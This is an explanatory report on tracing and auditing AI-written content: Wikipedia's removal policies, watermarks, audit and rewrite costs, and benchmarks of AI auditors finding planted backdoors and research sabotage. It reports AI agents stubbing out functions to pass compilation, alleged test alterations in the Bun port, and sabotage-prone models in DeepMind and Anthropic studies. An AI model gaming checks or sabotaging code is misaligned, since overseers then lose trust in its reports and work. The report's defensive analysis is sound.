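In August 2025, English Wikipedia let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes the evidence they can use. One kind is a phrase meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Another is a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or is unrelated to the subject, such as beetle research in an article about computer science.

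These signs suggest that nobody read the text before posting it, so they are safer grounds for deletion than style. They won't catch someone who removes the chatbot's greeting and checks that the cited papers exist. Staff at Wiki Education, a charity that trains new contributors, spot-checked those contributors' citations to make sure the sources were real, and the charity later warned that AI-generated text often contains claims its cited sources don't support. Someone has to read each source to find that kind of error.

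Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* recommends speedy deletion for an AI-written article if the text is obviously unreviewed and the page isn't worth keeping. If the subject deserves an article, the guide recommends rewriting the text or cutting it down to a stub. It also mentions a tool that highlights text some chatbots add to the links they supply. This text unintentionally shows that a link came from a chatbot, unless someone has shortened the link.

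Wikipedia's rules on writing with AI became stricter over the following months. A guideline of November 24, 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, editors extended the ban to generating or rewriting any article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the change had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 people. The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may use a language model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided they review the corrections and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages, under separate rules.

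German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 in February to ban AI-generated content. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, the ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders can permanently lose their accounts.

Wikipedia has also started to check text as people add it. English Wikipedia has used automatic filters for possible AI text since December 2025 and for possible AI-supplied citations since September 2026. On September 24, its editing tool began showing a warning by default when someone pastes text that contains hidden data from a major chatbot. Checking at this point takes little effort because the person adding the text is still there to say where it came from.

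### Removing one editor's work without reading it

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content closely resembles the recall of one model's work. Under it, volunteers can sometimes revert a whole series of an editor's changes without reviewing each one. If that editor is an article's only significant contributor, volunteers can also nominate the article for deletion. An administrator deletes it after five days if nobody objects and the nomination meets the rules.

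The guideline limits this power to cases where the editor has been blocked for AI use, has become inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or where other editors have agreed on mass removal in a public discussion. A blocked editor must have had time to appeal. The suspect changes must also match the timing and pattern of edits that are very likely AI-generated. The guideline treats edits from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as very unlikely to come from AI.

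Anyone can restore the removed text, but they then take responsibility for it. They have to check every source, confirm that it supports the text, and rewrite whatever breaks the rules. If an editor made 400 suspect changes and each takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 133 hours. Reverting them at one minute each would take less than seven hours, and volunteers would then spend time only on the passages that someone wants to keep.

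Greg Kroah-Hartman also proposed removing the University of Minnesota's Linux commits before reviewing them, but the kernel maintainers ended up reviewing them first. Wikipedia can remove text first because its articles depend on each other far less than parts of a program do. Deleting a paragraph about a bridge doesn't break the article on the river. Readers lose some accurate information, but it stays in the page's history unless an administrator deletes the whole article, and even then an editor can ask for it to be restored.

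A company could withdraw all suspect reports and general guidance, then restore each document once a named person has checked it. Withdrawing instructions that people need immediately, such as how to shut down a machine in an emergency, would be dangerous. It would be safer to keep those pages available with a warning and check them before the other documents.

Presumptive removal also depends on identifying the right editor, and mistakes harm people who are wrongly accused. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article and failing to get a remedy. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but the risk is plausible because some people naturally write in a style that others associate with chatbots.

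### The Scots Wikipedia clean-up

In 2020, the Scots-language Wikipedia had to remove thousands of unreliable articles written by a teenager in the United States. He didn't speak Scots but had been writing for the site since he was 12, apparently with good intentions. Verdict reports that he translated English articles one word at a time, often wrongly, and kept the English grammar.

Counts of his articles range from about 20,000, in Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020), to about 27,000, in the Scottish technology news site DIGIT. Another count was nearly 23,000. The highest count may include pages he expanded as well as those he created. Verdict and DIGIT both report that he made about 100,000 edits or more between 2013 and 2020.

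His edits were easy to find because they were all under one account, but judging them was much harder because it took people who could write Scots. Scots speakers and volunteers from other Wikipedias reviewed the articles and deleted most of his. The site shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and had about 34,000 in late 2026. The drop doesn't show exactly how many of his articles they deleted, because people also added new ones.

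Some Scots speakers had complained about the site for years, but the problem became widely known only after a Reddit post. A company could face the same delay if an AI writes documents in a specialist field where few of its staff can judge them. Anyone who had copied the articles before 2020, to teach the language or to train a language model, still had the bad Scots after Wikipedia deleted it.

### Marks that travel with text

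Wikipedia's volunteers search for AI-written text mostly by looking at accounts, dates and careless mistakes. A provenance mark could make this easier by identifying AI text directly. The two main kinds are metadata attached to a file and a watermark in the choice of words.

The C2PA standard, developed by a group of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to a file. The record can name the tool that made the file and list later edits, and it includes a hash that reveals any unrecorded change. This suits images and finished documents such as PDFs. But text copied from a PDF into an email doesn't carry the record with it, and saving the file in another format may also remove the record. A missing record, like a missing commit label, therefore doesn't prove that AI wasn't used.

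A statistical watermark stays with the words when someone copies them. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from several likely next words. A watermarking system, such as Google's SynthID, uses a secret key and the preceding words to slightly favour some of these choices. Readers cannot see the pattern, but someone with the key can test whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance.

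A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key favours half of all possible words at each point. Ordinary text will contain about 50% favoured words, and watermarked text might contain 60%. If the detector's cut-off allows false alarms on about 1% of ordinary texts, it would perform roughly like this:

| Watermarked text | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 400 words, unedited | 95% |
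| 400 words, half of them rewritten by a person | 36% |
| 50 words, unedited | 16% |

How well a real system works depends on the strength of the watermark and the type of text. The model can't hide a pattern in its word choices where only one word fits, as in a tax rate or a line of a settings file. Translating the text or asking another model to rephrase it may remove most of the watermark.

Published tests support the point that watermarks are easier to detect in longer text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues asked people to heavily paraphrase text carrying a different watermark from SynthID. Their detector needed about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) on average to recognise it, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Google's own trial of SynthID, which covered about 20 million responses from its Gemini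 chatbot, found that users rated watermarked and ordinary text equally highly. This result doesn't show how often the detector is wrong.

In 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors that work without a watermark, and none reached 80% accuracy. Paraphrasing the text made the results worse. Detectors and language models have changed since then, so these figures are a weak guide to current tools.

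For a recall, a watermark has an important advantage over a detector that looks for AI style, because a match could also identify the model if the company used a different key for each one. The investigator would need the company's help to check for the mark, because anyone who has the key can also learn how to remove or forge it.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated or manipulated. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty has applied since August 2, 2026, to systems that came onto the market on or after that day, and providers of older systems have until December 2, 2026, to comply.

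Under Article 50(4), people and organisations that use these systems must disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. This duty has applied since August 2, with no extra time for older systems.

Both duties have exceptions that matter for tracing. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* explains that providers don't have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing. According to Usercentrics' summary, a publisher doesn't have to disclose AI text if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets these conditions could print an AI-written article without telling readers. The AI provider would still have to mark the text, but the newspaper's editing might remove the mark.

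The European Commission's AI Office published a final code of practice on marking and labelling on June 10, 2026, according to the software company CrawlQ (2026). Companies can use the code to show that they are meeting their marking and labelling duties.

Article 50 would help the invoicing shop only a little. The shop doesn't have to label its staff manual, because the manual isn't a publication about a matter of public interest. The text model 4.2 wrote for it may carry a machine-readable mark, but the Act requires the mark to show only that the text is artificial, not which model produced it. Anything the shop generated before the marking duty applied may have no mark. The shop would be better off recording the model and the responsible person at the top of each document when someone first saves it.

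## What would it cost to audit years of AI-written code?

A company with 3 million lines of AI-written code in use would need about 9 to 35 person-years to read it all carefully once, depending on how closely people read. Repairs would take more time. AI auditors could do much of the reading for far less money, but in tests published in early 2026, the best of them missed about half of the faults researchers had planted.

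### The basic estimate

The cost in working hours is roughly:

```
hours = lines in scope × readers per line ÷ lines read per hour
        + repair + retesting
```

The reading rate affects the cost most, and it is also the least certain number. Programmers often quote 200 to 400 lines an hour, an old rule of thumb for ordinary review, where someone reads a small, recent change and can ask its author about it. Someone searching for code planted to do harm has to consider what each line could do with unexpected input, and often follow it into other files. I assume 50 lines an hour for this kind of reading, but that is a guess, and a company should time a few of its own staff before putting a rate in its budget.

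At 200 lines an hour, one reader would need 15,000 hours to read the 3 million lines. That is about 9 person-years, if a person works 1,700 hours a year. At 50 lines an hour, it would take 60,000 hours, or about 35 person-years. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the reading would cost $1.5 million at the faster rate and $6 million at the slower one. Having two people read every line independently would double both costs.

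These totals also assume that people read for every hour they work. Few people can study code closely all day. If four hours is the practical limit, the company would need about twice as many readers to finish by the same date, though they could do other work for the rest of the day.

### How much code is in scope

A company that knows which lines are suspect can leave out everything else. Suppose the whole codebase has 6.5 million lines, which is the size that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, report for a mid-sized software company. With one reader per line, the choice of scope changes the cost like this:

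| Scope | Lines | At 200 lines an hour | At 50 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-critical AI-written code | 300,000 | 1,500 hours (0.9 person-years) | 6,000 hours (3.5) |
| All AI-written code | 3,000,000 | 15,000 hours (8.8) | 60,000 hours (35) |
| Everything changed since the company began using AI | 4,500,000 | 22,500 hours (13) | 90,000 hours (53) |
| The whole codebase | 6,500,000 | 32,500 hours (19) | 130,000 hours (76) |

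The bottom two rows are for a company without AI labels. A detector can't safely shorten the list, since the best one tested missed half of the agents' commits. Dates can rule out code that hasn't changed since before the company used AI, which the third row assumes is 2 million lines. Even then, the missing labels add 1.5 million lines to the audit. Reading those lines would take 7,500 to 30,000 hours and cost $750,000 to $3 million at $100 an hour.

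The top row assumes that a tenth of the AI-written code is security-critical. This would include the code for logins, payments and permissions, anything that processes data from outside, and the scripts that build and install the programs. Reading only these parts saves a lot of time, but sabotage could be elsewhere, as in the xz case, where it was hidden in test files. A function that only formats dates may run with the same access to customer data as the payment code next to it. Reading less is safer if the company isolates the unread code.

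Searching for a known fault takes far less time. If the suspect model had used an outdated encryption function in 400 places, and each took 15 minutes to check, the job would take 100 hours.

Another option is to read a random sample. If the 3 million lines came from 30,000 commits of 100 lines each, reading 300 commits would take 150 to 600 hours. If the readers found a serious accidental bug in 15 of them, the company could expect about 1,500 such commits overall and use that estimate to decide whether a full audit was worthwhile. Sampling is a poor way to look for sabotage, because a single malicious commit could cause a disaster, and a sample of 300 would have only a 1% chance of including it.

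### What readers would mostly find

An audit would mostly turn up untidy code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* used automatic checkers to compare code before and after 302,579 labelled AI commits from 6,299 public projects, and counted the problems that appeared on the changed lines. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem. The rate ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Google's Gemini, though people may use the tools for different kinds of work.

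| Type of problem | Number introduced | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | A variable that nothing uses |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | A name the program never defined |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | A file path built from unchecked input |

Code smells make a program harder to maintain but don't usually stop it from working. The AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project, as were 22.8% of those more than nine months old.

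At these rates, 30,000 commits at the company with 3 million lines of code would have introduced about 5,100 correctness and security issues, of which about 1,160 would remain. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 14% of the reported problems weren't real, so the company might have about 1,000 real ones. If each takes three hours to fix and one to retest, the repairs would take roughly 4,000 hours. Nearly 10,000 code smells would also remain, but the company could leave those to ordinary maintenance.

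The real number could be very different. The study covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the problems were clustered, averaging more than 17 per affected commit. Automatic checkers also find only what someone has written a rule for, so they would miss an agent giving customers a 10% discount when the policy was 5%.

Someone who sees AI as an ordinary tool could reasonably argue that running these checkers is enough. They take little staff time, and most of what they find is the sort of thing teams fix anyway. The study compared AI tools only with each other, so it is no evidence that human code would have fewer of these problems. But it provides very little evidence about sabotage, because someone hiding a weakness would avoid the patterns that common checkers report.

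### Log4j took 33,000 hours in one department

Finding and fixing a single known flaw can take more work than reading 3 million lines at the ordinary rate. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours, or about 19 person-years, protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw. The Board, a government panel that reviewed major security incidents, found that this work delayed other important jobs, including the response to other vulnerabilities.

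The department was dealing with a publicly known flaw rather than reading code for unknown ones. A corrected version soon became available, but nobody had a full list of the programs that contained Log4j, so organisations had to search for it. They then had to install upgrades that might disrupt their own services, while researchers kept finding further flaws in Log4j.

The 33,000 hours therefore suggest that my formula may underestimate the work that comes after reading the code. The four hours I allow per repair cover changing the code and testing it, but not finding every machine and customer with the old version, which could easily take longer. The Board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, but that few organisations knew this.

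### ReactOS audited its whole codebase

ReactOS, a free operating system designed to run Windows programs, is a closer comparison. In January 2006, one of its developers alleged that parts of it came from disassembled Windows code. In response, the project announced that it would audit the entire source tree and rewrite any code that didn't meet the US "clean-room" standard. Under that standard, one person studies and describes the original program, and a different person writes new code from the description. The project warned that the audit "could take years".

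The codebase was in the same range as the example here; in *A New Direction*, Ionescu, one of the project's main developers, gives its size as "millions of lines of code". The volunteers had finished about 95% of the audit by around September 2006. In February 2007, OSNews quoted the project's leader, Aleksey Bragin, as saying that 3% remained and that the audit had found no suspicious or illegal code so far, only buggy code, which they had fixed or rewritten. The audit was still nearing completion in September 2007, so the first 95% took about eight months and the last 5% at least a year. One developer's explanation was that any tainted code would be in the part they had left until last. A company that estimates audit time by dividing its total lines by an average reading rate could underestimate how long the most difficult code will take.

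The ReactOS volunteers also had an easier question to answer, because they needed to know how someone had written each piece of code and could often ask that person. Four developers who had seen leaked Windows code told the project which parts they had seen, and the project barred them from working on those parts. A company can't rely on a suspect model to give an honest account of what it did.

Even so, the audit left some people doubtful, particularly developers of Wine, another project for running Windows programs. *LPGL functions in Reactos that are stub in Wine* (Krasuckas, 2006) quotes Dan Kegel's complaint that the audit "went awfully quickly" and had no neutral third party. Kegel said he would have trusted it more if ReactOS had worked with the Software Freedom Law Center, which was helping Wine with its own audit. In March 2007, Hailfinger (2007, *Code audit*) quoted another contributor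 who said Wine would accept nothing that might have come from ReactOS until an independent organisation had audited it. Hailfinger then asked whether Wine had ever finished its own audit. According to the last report he could find, which was a year old, it had covered half the code.

An audit by a company's own staff may be enough for its managers. If customers or regulators also need to believe the result, the budget should include an outside auditor, who will cost more and need time to learn the code.

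### Who would do the reading

The people best able to audit a program are usually the ones who already review its changes, and AI has given them more to review. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests had an AI label.

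| | Early 2025 or before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

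Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. Years later, an auditor can't tell from the record whether the reviewer read the change carefully before approving it. At this company, only about a fifth of the latest changes had written evidence that a person had engaged with the code.

Some teams have stopped having people review their code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." If a company with that rule later needed an audit, the auditors might be the first people to read the code.

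Code quality didn't obviously collapse at the AI-heavy company that He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that developers reverted stayed about the same, and AI-labelled changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes. But these measures count only problems that someone noticed, so they are better evidence about ordinary bugs than about anything hidden. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output.

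Auditing all the AI-written code would be hard while the company kept producing more. The codebase grew by about 2.5 million lines in 28 months, or roughly 89,000 a month. Ten full-time readers at 50 lines an hour would get through about 71,000 lines a month, so they would fall further behind every month. If the company distrusted only one model, it could stop the suspect code from growing by revoking that model's access. It would still have to take 35 engineers, who would normally be reviewing new changes, off other work for a year.

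### What AI auditors can find

An AI auditor can read millions of lines without fatigue, so the main question is how much it misses. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and asked AI agents to find the backdoors. The agents had standard tools for examining binaries but no source code. To pass, an agent usually had to locate the malicious function, not just report that one existed.

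In Grabowski and colleagues' February report, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the time. The researchers thought a skilled human analyst could have found the planted backdoors fairly easily. In one case, Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran commands, but classified this as a normal part of the program. Across the models tested, 28% of checks on clean programs produced a false alarm, while the researchers say a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%.

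The false alarm rate has since improved. The benchmark's results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% of the backdoors, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46% with no false alarms, but the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to show that the true false alarm rate is near zero.

A company auditing its own software would have the source code, which is easier to understand than a binary. Another benchmark tested AI auditors on source code from nine machine-learning research projects. Its makers produced 11 sabotaged versions, each with a small change that altered the project's results. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports that the best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a ROC AUC of 0.77, so it would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a clean one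 in about 77 of 100 pairs. It identified the sabotage on its first guess 42% of the time, and within five guesses 53% of the time.

People did slightly worse on the same benchmark. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter on safety research, reports that 31 auditors with AI help had an AUC of 0.68 and identified the sabotage 38% of the time. They had two hours for each codebase and could read an AI's audit before starting. A team with several weeks might do much better. Still, the result is a problem for the basic estimate, because it suggests that a company could pay for 60,000 hours of careful reading and miss a planted fault.

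Both benchmarks are small, and benchmark detection rates can also be wrong for other reasons. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits, reviewed EVMBench, a test of whether AI can find flaws in programs that run on blockchains. It found that at least four of the test's "high severity" flaws could not be exploited in practice, so an AI that reported them would have received credit for false alarms.

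The models in these tests also date from early 2026 or before, and progress has been fast. On the binary benchmark, the best score rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. A company planning an audit should test the models available at the time. It could add 20 known faults to a private copy of its code and count how many the auditors find. If they find 12, the detection rate is roughly 60%, although real sabotage may be harder to find than the planted faults. The auditing model should come from a different developer than the suspect model, because models from the same developer may share weaknesses.

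### What an AI audit might cost

Running the models is probably a small part of the cost. He and colleagues report that developers were each using about $856 worth of Claude Code a month by April 2026. If searching 3 million lines took as much usage as 100 of those developers in a month, it would cost about $86,000, which would pay for only 860 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The usage figure is a guess, and a thorough search with repeated passes could cost several times more.

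People then have to check what the AI reports. If the 3 million lines were divided into 3,000 parts of 1,000 lines each, and three of those parts contained planted harm, an auditor that finds 49% of planted faults and falsely flags 17% of clean parts would flag about 511 parts. One or two of those would be harmful. At 50 lines an hour, people would need about 10,200 hours to read the flagged parts, compared with 60,000 hours to read everything.

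With a false alarm rate of 1%, the auditor would flag only about 31 parts, and checking them would take about 630 hours. For this company, reducing false alarms from 17% to 1% would save about $960,000, more than ten times the assumed price of the search. The published rates come from whole compiled programs, so the rates may differ for small pieces of source code.

Running the same search three times would probably find fewer than 87% of the faults, the share expected if each pass had an independent 49% chance of finding each one. A model that has wrongly judged a piece of code harmless may well do so again. Using different models, or giving them different instructions, should make their mistakes less alike.

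### What a clean result shows

The better an audit is at finding sabotage, the more a clean result lowers the chance that the code was sabotaged. Suppose ten of 100 companies have sabotaged code, and all 100 do an audit that finds sabotage half the time. Five companies discover it and 95 get a clean result. Five of those 95 still have sabotaged code, so a clean result lowers a company's risk from 10% to about 5.3%. If the audit found sabotage 90% of the time, the risk would fall to about 1.1%.

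No realistic audit would bring the risk to zero. The flawed Log4j feature entered the project through its normal process in 2013, and the flaw became public only in late 2021. The flaw was accidental, and it was in public code that thousands of other programs relied on. A company's private code has far fewer readers, and someone who planted a flaw would have tried to hide it.

The right amount of auditing therefore depends on how likely sabotage was to begin with. Suppose a planted fault would cost the company $50 million, human readers would find it half the time, and there is an 80% chance that it would be in the security-critical code. For the AI search, suppose a detection rate of 46% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Each search would pay for itself only if the chance of sabotage was above a certain level:

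| Search | Approximate cost | Worth doing if the chance of sabotage is above |
|---|---|---|
| AI searches all 3 million lines and people check what it flags | $150,000 | 0.7% |
| One person reads each of the 300,000 security-critical lines | $600,000 | 3% |
| One person reads each of the 3 million lines | $6 million | 24% |

These thresholds leave out the value of finding ordinary bugs, which would make every search more worthwhile. They also depend heavily on the $50 million figure. For a hospital or a power company, the harm could be large enough to justify reading everything at a much lower level of suspicion.

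The company has to estimate the chance of sabotage from its reasons for distrusting the model. If it is replacing the model because of a contract dispute, it has learned nothing new about the code. If investigators have proof that someone tampered with the model's training to make it write weak code, the chance could be well above 24%.

Tests of models' behaviour give some evidence about the cases in between. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers put Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs designed to tempt them into sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the runs. In many of those runs the model was overeager, for example pursuing a goal too hard or getting carried away with a role. Most coding tasks offer no such temptation, so the figure can't be taken as the share of a model's ordinary commits that are harmful.

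A company may also be able to examine the suspect model itself, which could be much cheaper than examining its work. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person working with an automated auditing agent could recognise models trained to sabotage Anthropic. Together they identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide the sabotage. Finding nothing in such a test would therefore make open sabotage less likely, but would be much weaker evidence against concealed sabotage. A company auditing its code this way would also need the developer to keep the old model available.

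Doing the cheapest search first can save the company from paying for the others. If it starts with a 10% suspicion of sabotage and the AI search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5.7%. That is above the 3% threshold, so it is still worth having people read the security-critical code. If they also find nothing, the chance falls to about 3.5%, assuming that people and the AI don't tend to miss the same faults. The other 2.7 million lines started with 20% of the risk and would now hold about a third of what is left. Reading them would cost $5.4 million, which would be worthwhile only if the overall chance of sabotage were above about 65%. The company could stop there and spend some of the money it saved on isolating and monitoring the code that nobody has read. If it had started with a 50% suspicion, two clean results would leave the chance at about 25%. Reading the other 2.7 million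 lines still wouldn't be worthwhile, but it would be worth having someone new reread the security-critical code, which would hold about two thirds of the remaining risk.

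## What would it cost to rewrite the code instead?

Rewriting all 3 million AI-written lines would probably cost the company about $5 million to $11 million, compared with $1.5 million to $6 million to read them once. An AI could write the new code for around $0.9 million. The rest of the rewriting cost would go to paying people to work out what the code should do, check the replacement and move the business over to it.

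### Why programmers avoided rewrites

Programmers long regarded a full rewrite as the most expensive way to fix a program. A team that starts again has to rediscover many problems that the old code already solved, and meanwhile it must either freeze the old product or maintain both versions.

The classic warning against rewriting code from scratch is an April 2000 essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky. His example was Netscape, which threw away the code of its web browser and started again. Nearly three years passed between version 4.0 and the first public beta of the replacement. Willison (2026) recalls the essay while arguing that coding agents have changed the trade-off.

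Gergely explains in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, how rewrites overrun. A team guesses that a rewrite will take nine months, but developers keep adding features to the old program during that time, and the new one then needs them too. The rewrite can end up taking two years or more.

Even a finished replacement may have to run beside the original for a while. Google used the programming language Rust to rewrite Binder, the part of the Linux kernel through which Android apps communicate. TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) reports that the new driver entered the kernel in version 6.18 and that developers removed the old one in version 7.4. The kernel contained both drivers for six releases, or about a year, to replace about 11,470 lines of code.

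### How one engineer ported Bun in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought translating it to Rust would take three engineers who knew the code about a year.

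Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude deciding how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents.
2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the translator's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong.
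4. None of the new code worked at first, so agents divided up about 16,000 compiler errors and fixed them.
5. Agents then worked through the failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms.

Sumner used about 50 such workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once. He watched their output and, when something went wrong, usually changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. At one point, when he wanted the program to compile, the agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem had stopped a few hours later.

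Sumner merged the port on May 14. On Linux, the test suite ran 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. That leaves out Sumner's time, and as Willison points out, Sumner didn't have to pay for the tokens.

The port was cheap partly because nobody read all of it. The merge added about a million lines, which would take one person around 5,000 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Sumner compared many files himself but relied mainly on the tests and the AI reviewers.

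### What has gone wrong since

By July 8, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the Zig version ran a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. Zig always ran that step, but Rust removes the equivalent assertion from the finished product, along with any step inside it, so only the developers' test builds behaved correctly.

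Outsiders found problems as well. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a report, made two days after the merge, that a function could leave references to memory no longer in use, although Rust's rules should have prevented this. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 places where the code switches off some of Rust's safety checks. The cloud company Prisma runs the port in its own service and found it an improvement, but still says people need to audit the unsafe parts and review the translation.

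*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release in Rust on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists the dates that Sumner promised and missed, starting with July 7. The release also contained many new features, so the port can't account for the whole delay. Still, getting from merge to release took the team almost nine times as long as the agents took to write the code.

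Still, Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison took the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy as convincing evidence of this. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one. But Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and he chose how to describe the result. He says the team skipped or deleted no tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained someone had altered some tests so the Rust version would pass, which could be true even if none were skipped or deleted.

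### A much cheaper rewrite

In February 2026, Faulkner, an engineer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, used AI to build vinext, a replacement for the popular website framework Next.js. He reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work cost about $1,100 in tokens and that some customers were already using vinext in production. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) notes that Cloudflare labelled vinext experimental and untested at scale. Like Sumner, Faulkner was reporting his own success, and vinext helps Cloudflare sell hosting.

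The cheap rewrite had security flaws. *vinext* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, explains that most of the tests guiding the agents checked whether features worked. Years of security fixes in Next.js didn't automatically carry over, because no test required them. In *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, the research firm Forrester reports that Cloudflare's engineers said the agents had also repeated known vulnerabilities from the original.

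Gergely thinks other teams can repeat Bun's method if they have an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough test suite, and are willing to spend heavily on tokens. A company that has let one model write its code and its tests for three years may have neither the engineer nor the test suite.

### Who writes the replacement?

If the company distrusts AI-written code and asks an AI to replace it, the replacement will also be AI-written. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes this problem in Buz, a fork that continues the Zig version of Bun. Buz's author opposes using AI, but the version he started from, the last one before Bun was ported from Zig, already contained AI-written code. He thought it unrealistic to clean up about 600,000 lines by hand, so he plans to use AI for the clean-up and won't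 accept contributions from people until it is finished.

A second project, Cruller, kept people in charge of design and review. It made the work manageable by dropping Bun's package manager, test system and several other parts.

The right author depends on why the company lost trust:

| Author | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Don't share whatever went wrong with the model | Slow, and they make mistakes too |
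| An older model from the same developer | May predate the problem | Less capable, and may share some training data |
| Another developer's model | Unlikely to contain the same planted weakness | May make the same ordinary mistakes |
| Several models, with their results compared | Reveals mistakes that only one of them makes | Misses the mistakes they share |

Bun's translators and reviewers were all Claude, so the reviews wouldn't have helped a company that distrusted Claude. Separate sessions can catch one another's mistakes, but a weakness planted during training could affect all of them. Willison reports that the browser project Ladybird used tools from two developers, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to translate its JavaScript engine to Rust. A person directed the work and decided what to port.

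Using another developer's model gives less protection against ordinary mistakes than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. These were not coding tasks, so the rate for code could be quite different. But human programmers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain.

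Suppose two models each write the same 10,000 functions and get 200 of them wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on about four functions, and comparing their results would expose nearly all the other mistakes. If the second model repeated a quarter of the first one's mistakes, the comparison would miss those 50.

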